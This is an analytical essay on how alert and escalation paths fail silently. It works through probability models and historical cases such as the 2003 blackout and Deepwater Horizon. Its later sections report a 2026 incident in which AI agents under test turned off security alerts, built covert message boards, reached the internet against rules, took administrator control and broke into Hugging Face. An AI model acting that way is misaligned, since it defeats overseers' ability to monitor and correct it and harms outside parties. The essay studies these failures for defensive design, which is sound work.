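People also condense information when they pass it on. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes an 86-year-old woman who received ten times her correct dose of digoxin, a heart drug, for four days after moving between institutions, and died. The medication list that came with her gave her dose as a number without a unit. As in the UCSF case, the number was passed on but its meaning changed. The pharmacist's computer warned that the dose exceeded the maximum, and the pharmacist overrode the warning.

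A person's doubts can also get lost in a hand-off. At UCSF the order passed from the pharmacist to a dispensing robot, which packed the 38.5 pills. Wachter thinks a technician counting pills from a jar would have stopped to ask about the order. The nurse who received the pills was working on an unfamiliar floor and thought the order strange. But she knew it had come through a doctor and a pharmacist, and the barcode scanner confirmed that the pills matched it. She was not told that the doctor and the pharmacist had each overridden an alert.

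The nurse's reasoning would have been sound if the earlier checks had been careful. If a doctor and a pharmacist each catch 95% of gross overdoses independently, one in 400 gets past both. If each overrides nine alerts in ten without reading them and has no other way to notice the error, 81% get past both. The order looks the same to the nurse in either case. She would have needed to know how the others had handled the warning, for instance from a note that two people had overridden an alert about a 38-fold overdose.

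Conversation used to carry some of this information. Wachter told Sehgal that a worried nurse could once tap a doctor on the shoulder, but the doctor may now be two floors away at a computer. A phone call would still work, though it takes more effort and confidence, and the UCSF nurse was afraid of looking foolish.

Measures that reduce fatigue can make hand-offs more frequent. When American hospitals shortened junior doctors' hours, the doctors were less exhausted but handed patients over more often, and Wachter recalled a chaotic year or two at UCSF before the hospital organised its hand-offs properly. Rotating the people who supervise AI agents would have the same side effect. If a crucial detail has a 90% chance of surviving each hand-off, its chance of surviving three is 0.9³, or about 73%. Longer shifts would avoid some of these losses but cause more fatigue, so a team that rotates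 its reviewers should also plan what they tell each other at hand-offs.

### Several copies, one cause

An obvious defence against a lossy channel is to send the message more than once. If each copy has a probability p of getting lost, and the copies fail independently, the probability that all k copies fail is

P(all fail) = pᵏ

With p = 0.1, three copies fail together only once in 1,000 times. However, they may share something that can fail, such as a mail server, a power supply or an out-of-date list of contacts. If this shared fault strikes with probability q and destroys every copy, the formula becomes

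P(all fail) = q + (1 − q) × pᵏ

The table compares the two formulas for p = 0.1 and a shared fault that strikes once in 100 times.

| Copies sent | All fail, no shared fault | All fail, with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.001% |

The second copy is well worth sending, but copies after the third add almost nothing, because the shared fault keeps the failure rate from falling below 1%. Halving the rate of that fault would help far more than sending a hundred extra copies.

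If a summary omits the dangerous event, sending it by email, text message and pager only repeats the omission. UCSF's barcode scanner had the same limit. It compared the pills with the order, so it was bound to approve a wrong order that the robot had filled correctly. A comparison with the dose the boy took at home would have been a more independent check, because the mistake in the hospital's order could not have affected that dose.

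Backups often share a cause of failure with what they protect. Jarmak describes an incident in which a database and its recovery data were in the same "failure domain", meaning a single fault or action could affect both. A recovery procedure can also pass its tests even though it uses the same passwords as the main system, so anyone who steals them can destroy both.

Testing each channel separately does not reveal the shared fault. In the example, each channel loses 10.9% of its messages, and a tester who assumed independence would calculate that all three fail together 0.13% of the time. The true figure is about eight times higher. To find the shared fault, the tester has to send the same message through all the channels at once and record when none arrives. Because the fault occurs only once in 100 messages, the tester needs about 300 test messages for a 95% chance of seeing it at least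 once, which would take two and a half years at ten tests a month.

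## How an alert path stops working without anyone noticing

If every copy of a warning fails to arrive, the recipient sees nothing, just as on a day without danger. A silent failure is a fault that stops alerts from arriving and gives no sign that they have stopped. It can last for months because nobody has a reason to look for it.

### Silence as evidence

Suppose there is a 1% chance that an alert path has been dead for the past t weeks. A working path would deliver an average of r alerts a week at random moments, so the chance that it delivers none in t weeks is e^(−rt). A dead path is certain to deliver none. Bayes' rule then gives

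P(dead | silence) = 0.01 / [0.01 + 0.99 × e^(−rt)]

Assume there is a 1% chance that an alert path is broken. If a working path normally carries one alert a week, it has only a 1.8% chance of carrying none for four weeks, so four weeks without an alert raise the probability that the path is broken to about 36%. If a working path normally carries one alert a year, it has a 93% chance of carrying none for four weeks, and the probability that it is broken stays near 1%.

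| Normal rate of alerts | Probability that the path is dead after four silent weeks | Silence needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One a day | Over 99.9% | 4.6 days |
| One a week | 36% | 4.6 weeks |
| One a month | 2.5% | 4.6 months |
| One a year | 1.1% | 4.6 years |

False alerts therefore happen to show that the alert path is working. In the million-action example, the monitor raises about 10,000 alerts a day, so after 40 seconds of silence, a broken path would be as likely as a working one. If engineers improved the monitor until half of its alerts were true, it would raise only 19 a day, and the silence would have to last nearly six hours to justify the same suspicion. The improvement is still well worth having, but a quieter system needs a signal sent specifically to show that the path still works.

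Noise is also an unreliable guide to whether a path is working. Real alerts cluster, so long gaps are more common on a working path than the formula implies. And a path can fail in part. If one of the company's 20 specialised monitors stops, the total falls from about 20,000 alerts a day to 19,000, and the reviewers' queue looks just as busy.

### Where silent failures come from

The table lists six conditions that can silence a path. They differ in what they leave behind for someone to find.

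| Condition | Example | Why nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| The alert software crashes behind a live display | A control room's screens work, but its alarms have frozen | The screens look as they do on a quiet day |
| Someone switches alerts off or filters them out | An engineer mutes an alert during a repair and forgets to restore it | The change was deliberate, so it triggers no fault message |
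| The software treats invalid input as normal | A monitor gives a log entry it cannot read a risk score of zero | A missing measurement looks like a safe one |
| The contact list is out of date | Pages go to an engineer who left last year | The sender's log shows a sent message |
| Nobody acknowledges a page | The phone is in a locker | The sender's log shows a delivered message |
| The alert system depends on what it watches | A network monitor sends its warnings over the same network | The warning fails together with the network |

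When a contact list is out of date or a page goes unanswered, the system still has a record of the alert, so anyone who compares alerts with responses can find the gap. A crashed process or an overly broad filter may leave no record. Someone then has to learn of the dangerous event from another source and ask why no alert came.

### The blackout of August 2003

On August 14, 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread across the north-eastern United States and into Canada. It left 50 million people without electricity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. *August 14th Blackout*, the official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, traced the start of the failure to the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, where the alarm software stalled shortly after 2:14 p.m.

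The software had become stuck on a single alarm while new data piled up behind it. The rest of the control system generally kept collecting correct measurements, and the operators could still call up displays and control equipment. They did not know that the alarms had failed, so they took the silence to mean that the network was operating normally.

At 2:41 the server that ran the alarm software failed, and a backup took over automatically. But the software was still stalled when it transferred to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Both failures paged the computer support staff, who did not tell the operators. By 3:08 the support staff had restarted the main server. Their diagnostics showed every expected process running, so they believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen.

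There were other clues in the control room. Paper charts of network conditions kept scrolling, but while the servers were down the pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading. The task force found no indication that any operator noticed.

At 2:27, a high-voltage line disconnected for a moment. Five minutes later, American Electric Power (AEP), the neighbouring company that owned the other end of the line, rang FirstEnergy about it, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen nothing. Between 3:05 and 3:41, that line and two others touched overgrown trees and shut down. AEP rang again at 3:19 with confirmation from equipment at the site, and FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had received no alarms and saw no problem. AEP's own alarms were working, but FirstEnergy's failed alarm had misled its staff, and a minute later they decided to treat their correct evidence as a "fluke".

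The operators dismissed calls about line failures because no alarm had sounded, when they could have treated the calls as evidence that the alarms were dead. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the alarms are dead, and that one in 50 callers who report a line failure is mistaken. If the alarms work, a report lacks a matching alarm only when the caller is mistaken, which happens 2% of the time. If the alarms are dead, every report lacks one. A single call without a matching alarm therefore raises the probability that the alarms are dead from 1% to 34%, and a second, independent call raises it to 96%.

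At 3:42, after more calls from power stations and the regional grid coordinator, a FirstEnergy operator told the support staff that nothing seemed to be updating. By 3:46, only cutting power to a large block of customers around Cleveland and Akron might have averted the blackout, and the task force thought even this may have come too late. The loss of another line at 4:06 set off the uncontrollable part of the collapse.

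NERC oversees the reliability of the North American grid. Its report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, names the lack of any system for detecting a failed alarm as one of the causes. It adds that on a typical day the alarm printer would have recorded scores of routine alarms in the roughly 90 minutes before the operators became suspicious. Those alarms incidentally showed that the system was working, but nothing in the control room was set up to notice when they stopped. If "scores" means 40, they normally came a little over two minutes apart on average, and a program that simply counted them could have raised serious doubts within about 10 minutes.

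NERC traces the blackout to people's decisions and omissions, including FirstEnergy's failure to keep trees away from its lines, and warns against blaming the alarm software alone. If the support staff had fully tested the alarms after the restart, for example, they could have found them frozen at 3:08, when only one of the three lines had failed.

Expecting the software never to fail was unrealistic. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that the fault lay in a program compiled from about four million lines of code. FirstEnergy's staff said the alarms had failed before, though not in this way.

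The regional coordinator, MISO, should have served as a backup, but its main early-warning tool was also out of action. The tool normally ran every five minutes. Just after noon an analyst switched off the automatic runs to trace a data error, corrected the error, forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch. Colleagues discovered this at about 2:40, but by then a second data error was preventing the tool from working. The tool returned to full automatic operation at 4:04, about two minutes before the collapse began.

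### The general alarm on Deepwater Horizon

MISO's warning tool stayed off because an analyst forgot to switch it back on, but managers on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon left an automatic alarm off deliberately. On April 20, 2010, gas from a blown-out well enveloped the rig and exploded, killing 11 of the crew. Mike Williams, a senior technician, later told federal investigators that the general alarm, which could have warned everyone aboard, was "inhibited". He said managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning (Claims Journal, 2010). According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Williams had reported the setting to his supervisors, who said they had orders to leave it that way.

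Transocean, the rig's owner, replied that the setting was intentional and followed accepted maritime practice. In a statement reproduced in Stabroek News' *Key rig alarm disabled before blast* (2010), it said the rig had hundreds of separate fire and gas alarms, all in good condition and monitored from the bridge. Fox News quotes a further explanation that a person on the bridge controls the general alarm and sounds it "only when conditions require". The company also cited an inspection from that month that found no gas detectors inhibited except those under repair.

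Both accounts can be true, because every detector may work even if a person has to sound the general alarm. The rig's chief mechanic wrote that he heard multiple gas alarms go off, so detection did not fail completely. But with the general alarm set to manual, silence meant only that nobody on the bridge had sounded it. People asleep in their cabins could no longer rely on it to wake them whenever the detectors found gas.

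Transocean had a reasonable argument that too many false alarms are a safety risk, as research on the cry-wolf effect suggests. But a manual link can fail when everything happens at once. *Critical Alarms*, a commentary on the shipping news site gCaptain, argues that too few people were on watch to activate all the safety systems by hand, and that the speed of events overwhelmed them.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), as quoted in gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, lists failings that hampered efforts to prevent or limit the disaster. They include the bypassing of gas alarms and automatic shutdown systems, poor maintenance of electrical equipment, and a lack of training. None of these sources establishes how many of the 11 people who died would have survived if the general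 alarm had been automatic.

### The stall warning on Air France 447

An alert can also stop because its designers never considered the conditions in which it would matter most. On June 1, 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot then disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

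A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The warning then stopped, even though the stall had deepened. It relied on small vanes that measure the angle of the oncoming air, which are reliable only in a fairly strong airflow. The software therefore treated the angle as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, partly to prevent false warnings. Without a valid angle, it could not give a stall warning.

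The stall warning on flight 447 stopped when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, because the system then treated the angle-of-attack reading as invalid. This rule is sensible for an aircraft moving slowly along the ground. But flight 447 was falling with its nose up, so little air entered its forward-facing speed probes and the measured airspeed dropped below the limit. When the pilot lowered the nose, the correct response to a stall, the measured speed rose and the warning started again. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

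Nobody can know whether either pilot reasoned this way. They had already failed to respond to nearly a minute of continuous warning, so better warning logic might not have saved the aircraft. The BEA still recommended reviewing how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds.

When a measurement is unusable, software can treat it as safe, treat it as dangerous or report it as unknown. The Washington Metro's track circuits treated a lost signal as dangerous, which stops trains when a wire breaks but also causes many false readings. Reporting "unknown" avoids wrongly indicating safety or danger. On flight 447, a message that the stall warning was unavailable would at least have helped the pilots distinguish the loss of the warning from the end of the stall.

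### Alert systems that depend on what they watch

An alert system may share its power supply, network or passwords with the system it monitors. When Facebook's network went down for about six hours on October 4, 2021, the company's engineers also lost many of the internal tools they would have used to find the fault. These dependencies are easy to overlook because they have no effect until the monitored system fails.

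If the monitored system is an AI agent with permission to change software, the alert system may depend on the agent's good behaviour. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened its internal monitoring twice that month, once by turning off automatic alerts to its security team, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026). *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the company had no satisfactory explanation and was assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring.

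### Heartbeats and watchdog timers

A heartbeat is a "still working" signal whose absence raises an alert. The sender transmits it at fixed intervals, perhaps once a minute, and a receiver restarts a timer each time it arrives. If the timer runs out, the receiver alerts someone by a route that doesn't pass through the sender. A crash, a cut cable and a disabled monitor all stop the signal, so the designer doesn't have to predict which will happen.

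The receiver needs to tolerate some missing heartbeats, because networks lose messages. If 1% of heartbeats go missing at random, a receiver that alerts on every miss produces about 14 false alerts a day. If it waits for three misses in a row, it produces about one false alert every two years and still detects a dead sender within roughly three minutes.

A heartbeat tests only the components it passes through. One sent by a small separate program on FirstEnergy's server would have continued for almost half an hour after the alarm software stalled. A more useful heartbeat would have been a dummy alarm sent through the alarm software to the operators' desks.

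The receiver can fail too, so it needs another machine to check it. Some organisations instead send a person a daily "all systems normal" email. This is a weak substitute, because people soon stop reading these emails and can easily overlook a day when none arrives.

A watchdog timer is a countdown, often on a separate chip, that a program has to keep resetting. If the program freezes, the countdown reaches zero, and the timer restarts the computer or puts the equipment into a safe state. It can do this in a fraction of a second, without a network or a person.

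A watchdog timer runs out if a program stops resetting it, but a faulty program may keep resetting it. NERC describes the FirstEnergy fault as an infinite loop, in which a program repeats the same steps forever. If one of those steps resets the timer, the timer never runs out. Programmers can avoid this by having the program reset the timer only after finishing a useful piece of work, such as processing one alarm completely. On a quiet system there may be no alarms to process, so the program also needs regular dummy alarms.

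Restarting doesn't always remove a fault either. FirstEnergy's quick restart left the alarms frozen, and its staff learned only after the blackout that they would have needed to shut down and restart the whole system. They had considered doing so at about 3:42, but by then the network was so precarious that the operators did not want to lose their remaining displays. A watchdog timer that restarts a computer should therefore also notify someone, so that they can check whether the restart worked.

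### Test alerts and acknowledgements

An end-to-end test alert starts with an artificial event at the sensor and ends with confirmation that the warning reached its recipient. The company in the million-action example could have a test agent take a harmless but forbidden action every hour, while separate software checks that an alert appears in the reviewers' queue within five minutes. This would reveal a monitor that has stopped running, an overly broad filter or a broken link between two programs, even if each part passed its own test.

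A test alert would reveal failures only on the route it follows. If someone has muted alerts about password files, a test that uses a different rule will still pass. Software may also recognise the test's label and handle it differently from a real alert. A test sent when few other alerts are arriving cannot show whether the path would cope with an alarm flood.

Tests add noise as well. If a system raises one true alert a year and its owner tests it every week, 52 of the 53 messages the recipient sees are tests. The owner can reduce this noise by having software confirm most tests and sending only a few to a person. Those few are still necessary because software cannot confirm that the person knows what to do.

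An acknowledgement with a timeout covers the last part of the path. The recipient has to confirm an alert within a set time, or the system passes it to someone else. If each person on the list has an 80% chance of answering within five minutes of being alerted, and their absences are unrelated, the chance that somebody has answered is 80% after five minutes, 96% after ten and 99.2% after fifteen. The third person is alerted only after ten minutes, which is too late if the danger causes harm before then.

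Timeouts deal well with an unanswered phone or one outdated entry in the contact list. If the whole list is out of date, the alert will run through it without an answer, so the system needs a final step, such as ringing a staffed control desk or triggering a protective action. On an oil rig, for instance, the general alarm could sound automatically unless the bridge cancelled it within a minute. That would spare the crew many false alarms but still wake them if the bridge was overwhelmed.

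An acknowledgement shows that someone pressed a button, but the people who need the warning may still not have it. FirstEnergy's support staff received their pages and went to work on the servers, but the operators still didn't know about the failure. A system that tracked acknowledgements would have recorded a success. When an alarm system fails, the alert should require confirmation from both the people who repair the system and the people who rely on it. Acknowledgements also can't help if the software never creates an alert.

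### Proof tests

Some parts of a path are too disruptive to test every hour, because an engineer may have to release gas at a detector, evacuate a building or shut down a machine. These parts need a proof test, which is a thorough check done at longer intervals to find and repair hidden faults.

Suppose silent failures occur at random at an average rate of λ a year (in the queueing formula, λ was the arrival rate of alerts), and engineers test the path every τ years. If λτ is small, the probability that the path has died by a time t after the last test is about λt. This rises steadily from zero just after a test to λτ just before the next one, so its average is

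Average probability of failure on demand = λτ / 2

"On demand" means when a dangerous event calls for an alert. If a path fails silently once every ten years on average, λ is 0.1 per year. With yearly tests, the path has about a 5% chance of not working when an alert is needed. Monthly tests reduce this to 0.42%, and weekly tests to 0.10%. The 1% assumed in the silence example corresponds to a test about every ten weeks.

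These figures assume that the test finds every fault. The test button on many smoke alarms checks the battery and the horn but not whether smoke can reach the sensor. Suppose a monthly test covers faults that make up 90% of λ, and the other 10% remain hidden until engineers replace the equipment after ten years. The average probability is then

0.9 × 0.1 × (1/12) / 2 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 / 2 = 0.4% + 5% = 5.4%

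Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the small share of faults that the test cannot detect. Testing weekly instead of monthly would leave the total risk above 5%, whereas one complete test a year would reduce it to about 0.9%. Similarly, a heartbeat may detect some faults within minutes, but it doesn't change the risk from the others.

Tests can also cause silent failures, because engineers often have to mute a path before testing it and may forget to restore it, as MISO's analyst did after a repair. If this happens after one test in 1,000, and the next test reveals it, the path is down for an extra 0.1% of the time on average, however often engineers test it. With weekly tests, this adds as much downtime as random faults do. Engineers can catch most of these errors by sending one end-to-end alert after restoring the path.

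A proof test shows whether equipment works as its designers intended, so the stall warning on flight 447 would have passed. Someone would have had to test the software with extreme combinations of readings, such as a steep angle and a very low airspeed, to find the problem.

The formula also assumes that failures and dangers are unrelated. Lightning can both start a fire and cut the power to the fire alarm, and an intruder may disable a camera before breaking in. In these cases the path is far more likely to be dead during an emergency than on an average day. A test can reveal this weakness only if it reproduces the emergency's conditions, for example by cutting the power before setting off the detector.

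## What the first responder may decide, and the 2026 OpenAI case

Even when an alert path works and someone reads the warning, that person may not act on it or pass it on. They may find a plausible explanation, lack the authority to stop anything, or decide to wait for better evidence. In June 2026, staff at OpenAI traced an alert to the company's own AI agents and advised against stopping them. Two weeks later, agents in the same kind of test broke into another company. Whether the advice was sound depends partly on how sure a responder should be before stopping something.

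### When to pause

A responder can let a system run or pause it while someone investigates. Let p be the probability that the system will do serious harm if it keeps running, L the avoidable loss, meaning the loss that a pause would prevent, and C the cost of pausing. Letting the system run has an expected cost of p × L. A pause costs C whether or not there was any danger. The responder should therefore pause when

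p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

If a pause costs $50,000 and would prevent a loss of $10 million, a 0.5% chance of that loss is enough to justify pausing, so a responder who is 99% sure that nothing is wrong should still pause.

Courts weigh precautions in a similar way. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that an owner is negligent for omitting a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of reasoning to AI agents, arguing that a responsible director could not authorise an agent without some means of limiting and revoking its authority.

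Many responders instead ask whether the alert is true. People usually answer yes only when they think something is more likely than not, so asking this sets the threshold at 50%, a hundred times the pause rule's threshold in the example. A 50% threshold would be right only if the avoidable loss were $100,000, twice the cost of the pause.

Experience won't necessarily correct the mistake. Suppose a responder receives 200 alerts a year, each with a 5% chance of real danger. Pausing for all of them would cost $10 million and prevent ten losses worth $100 million. A responder who waits for a 50% probability pauses for none of them, and nothing bad happens after 190 of the 200 decisions.

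The rule doesn't always favour a pause. In the million-action example, about 0.095% of alerts are true, so a single alert with no further evidence would not justify a $50,000 pause to prevent a $10 million loss. A pause is justified once the probability of danger exceeds 0.5%, and one piece of evidence about five times as common in dangerous cases as in harmless ones is enough to reach that level. To reach 50%, the evidence would have to be more than 1,000 times as common in dangerous cases.

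Responders often let a system run while they investigate, but a short pause should need less evidence than a long one, unless restarting is expensive. Suppose the $50,000 is the cost of a full day's pause, so half an hour costs about $1,000. If a dangerous system has a 10% chance of doing its damage during a half-hour investigation, pausing first is worthwhile whenever p is above about 0.1%.

Nobody knows L precisely in advance, but if the loss in the example were only $2 million, the bar would rise to 2.5%, still far below 50%. A bigger uncertainty is how much of the loss a pause would prevent. If the system has already copied private data to the internet, stopping it won't bring the data back.

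The responder's incentives also differ from the organisation's. Everyone can see who stopped a colleague's experiment for nothing, but a responder who lets it run will share the blame with many others if it goes wrong. By the same formula, someone who fears a needless stop half as much as a missed disaster will wait until the probability of disaster reaches 50% before stopping the experiment. Organisations can correct for this by deciding in advance who may pause a system and what happens when that person is unsure.

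### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account the following month in the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the internet, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage.

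The agents had access to an internal store of software packages called Artifactory. On May 12, an agent in a training run left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating an improvised message board. By May 26, agents had also used the store to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some of the internet access. OpenAI does not say what the team did about it.

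On June 27, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a systematic check of which services on a network will respond. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped.

The agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the day before that alert, and kept it for more than a week. Their heavy use of Artifactory caused an outage late on July 4, and another alert followed on July 5. This time the responders found the administrator-level break-in. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws they knew about and brought up a rebuilt version. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting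 and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant.

Soon after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. Over the next few days they found Hugging Face credentials that other people had exposed online, and they used those credentials in the break-in on July 11. The agents eventually ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

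Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19 a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving OpenAI's internal accounts. On July 20 investigators found credentials that matched ones Hugging Face had replaced after the attack, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

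The table assigns each event to one of the five stages of an escalation path.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did | Where the warning stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Unknown | After noticing, at judgement or on the way to someone with authority |
| June 27 | A port sweep, which they traced to agents in an evaluation | Advised against stopping the evaluation | Judgement |
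| July 5 | An outage and an administrator-level break-in | Rebuilt the store and resumed evaluations two days later | Judgement again, because the repair dealt with the store and not with the agents' behaviour |
| July 11–13 | No alert that OpenAI reports | Nothing | Detection |
| July 19 | Unusual activity involving internal accounts | Began stopping the evaluations about five and a half hours later | It passed all five stages, but six days after the intrusion ended |

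The July 19 alert came from an attempt by agents to take over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this separate attempt played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had not made it, OpenAI might have learned of its role in the intrusion only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

Even the successful response was slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and gained full control of an underlying machine.

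### Alerts that stopped and monitors that were not running

On June 27 and July 5, monitoring worked and people received the alerts. But during the intrusion itself, the monitoring best suited to detect it was not running on these agents. OpenAI has long used programs that check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misconduct. The company had focused this monitoring on agents that wrote code for its own staff, and less on research tests and training runs. For the test, it had also removed the filters that normally block customers' dangerous cybersecurity requests, because the test was meant to measure those abilities.

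Press accounts tend to treat these failures as one. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Both descriptions fit the events of July 11 to 13 well, but on June 27 an alert reached on-call staff who understood much of it.

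Each failure needs its own remedy. If OpenAI had only added monitors, responders would have received more alerts like the one they had already let pass. New response rules alone would not have helped during the intrusion, because responders had nothing to respond to.

A pause on June 27 might have led responders to the agents' administrator access eight days sooner. It might not have prevented the intrusion, because OpenAI interrupted its cybersecurity evaluations in early July and the intrusion happened after they resumed. The research model had been in training while the original message board existed, so it may have learned to look for such channels, and rebuilding Artifactory could not undo that learning.

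The pause rule therefore also applies to restarting. Before resuming, someone should compare the loss from another day's pause with the loss an incomplete repair could allow, multiplied by the probability that the repair is incomplete. Anyone who thought the problem was a flaw in one piece of software would have underestimated that probability. The responders identified the message board on June 27, but in early July the leaders still did not understand its significance.

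It matters that such findings reach the same person, because two teams that each know of only one may both reasonably let the system run. Suppose the initial probability of serious harm is 0.1%, and the May observation and the June alert are each four times as common in dangerous cases as in harmless ones. Either finding alone raises the probability to about 0.4%, below the 0.5% bar in the earlier example. If they are independent, the two together raise it to about 1.6%, more than three times the bar.

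### Judging the June 27 decision

OpenAI writes that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says more bluntly that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The article interprets OpenAI's report and has no separate evidence about the warnings.

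METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, also examined the incident, but Forlini notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, after the three earlier warnings. The account of those warnings therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own investigation, although the company says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings. OpenAI has an interest in how the public sees these decisions, but its account of the June 27 advice is more believable because that advice embarrasses the company.

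Knowing how events turned out makes the warnings look clearer than they were. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who knew the ending judged it more likely than the others did, and tended to believe they would have predicted it without being told. A fair judgement of the June 27 advice has to use only what the on-call staff could have known that day.

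There were reasonable grounds for letting the evaluation run. ExploitGym tests hacking, so a port sweep during it may have looked like ordinary test activity. OpenAI's account mentions no sign at that point of damage to anyone outside the company. Security teams also spend much of their time looking for intruders, and would normally close a case after tracing the suspicious activity to their company's own test. OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons, but says that agents' behaviour may not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

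However, the activity was not necessarily safe just because the evaluation had caused it. The sandbox was supposed to isolate the agents, but the responders had found them communicating with each other and using a shared service to reach further into the network. This gave the responders reason to doubt that the sandbox would contain them.

At the costs in the earlier example, a pause was the right decision if the staff thought there was at least a one in 200 chance of serious harm, even if they did not predict an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has not published the cost of stopping the evaluation or how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, so nobody outside the company can do the calculation properly. The advice looks wrong even without hindsight, unless such alerts were very common or a stop was very expensive.

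California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. According to NPR, the state claims the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If one in 80 such episodes led to a serious breach, the probability would be 1.25%, above the bar in the example. This estimate is crude. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed attacks. They may also include episodes that OpenAI found only by searching old records after July, which staff could not have counted in June.

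OpenAI and California disagree about how predictable the attack was. OpenAI attributes it to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including test problems that may have been impossible to solve and agents trained to be highly persistent. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Both could be partly right, because few people would have predicted the particular sequence of events, but escape is an obvious risk when a company tests hacking agents. Blycha and colleagues note that legal foreseeability generally depends on the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

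### The employees' warnings

Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman reported in The New York Times on September 29, 2026, that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the attack. According to emails the newspaper saw, the employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models would be ready on time. The employees told the newspaper that no additional security measures followed. Marcus (2026) reproduces the opening of the Times article in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

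Unlike the June alert, these warnings came from people, concerned a general weakness, and reached executives who had the authority to fix it. They failed at the action stage of the escalation path, or at the judgement stage if the executives did not believe them. They also pointed to a different fault, missing monitoring, which more cautious on-call staff could not have supplied.

The emails are stronger evidence than the employees' memories would be, but the newspaper's sources are anonymous and readers cannot see the full exchange. Hindsight can distort this account too, because staff at a large company raise many concerns and reporters look for the ones that came true. California's complaint also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, another untested claim. In reply to the lawsuit, OpenAI told NPR that every major AI laboratory has identified the same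 challenge and that it has worked constructively with the attorney general's office.

If the Times's account is accurate, executives knew of the gap and chose speed, so the lack of monitoring in July was not simply an oversight. The evidence supports this conclusion better than Marcus's broader claim that the report proves the company cannot be trusted. The reported reply also shows the kind of schedule pressure that might make on-call staff hesitate to stop a test, though nothing public links it to the June 27 advice.

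### Target in 2013

In a better-documented case, people at the American retailer Target received an alert and did not act on it. Thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the company in late 2013. Staff of the US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation analysed the theft in *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), relying largely on press reports.

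The thieves entered Target's network with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor. On November 30, FireEye security software raised an alert as the thieves installed a program to send out the card data. A monitoring team in Bangalore passed the alert to Target's security staff in Minneapolis, who took no action. The thieves began sending out data on December 2. Target removed the malicious software only after the US Justice Department contacted it on December 12.

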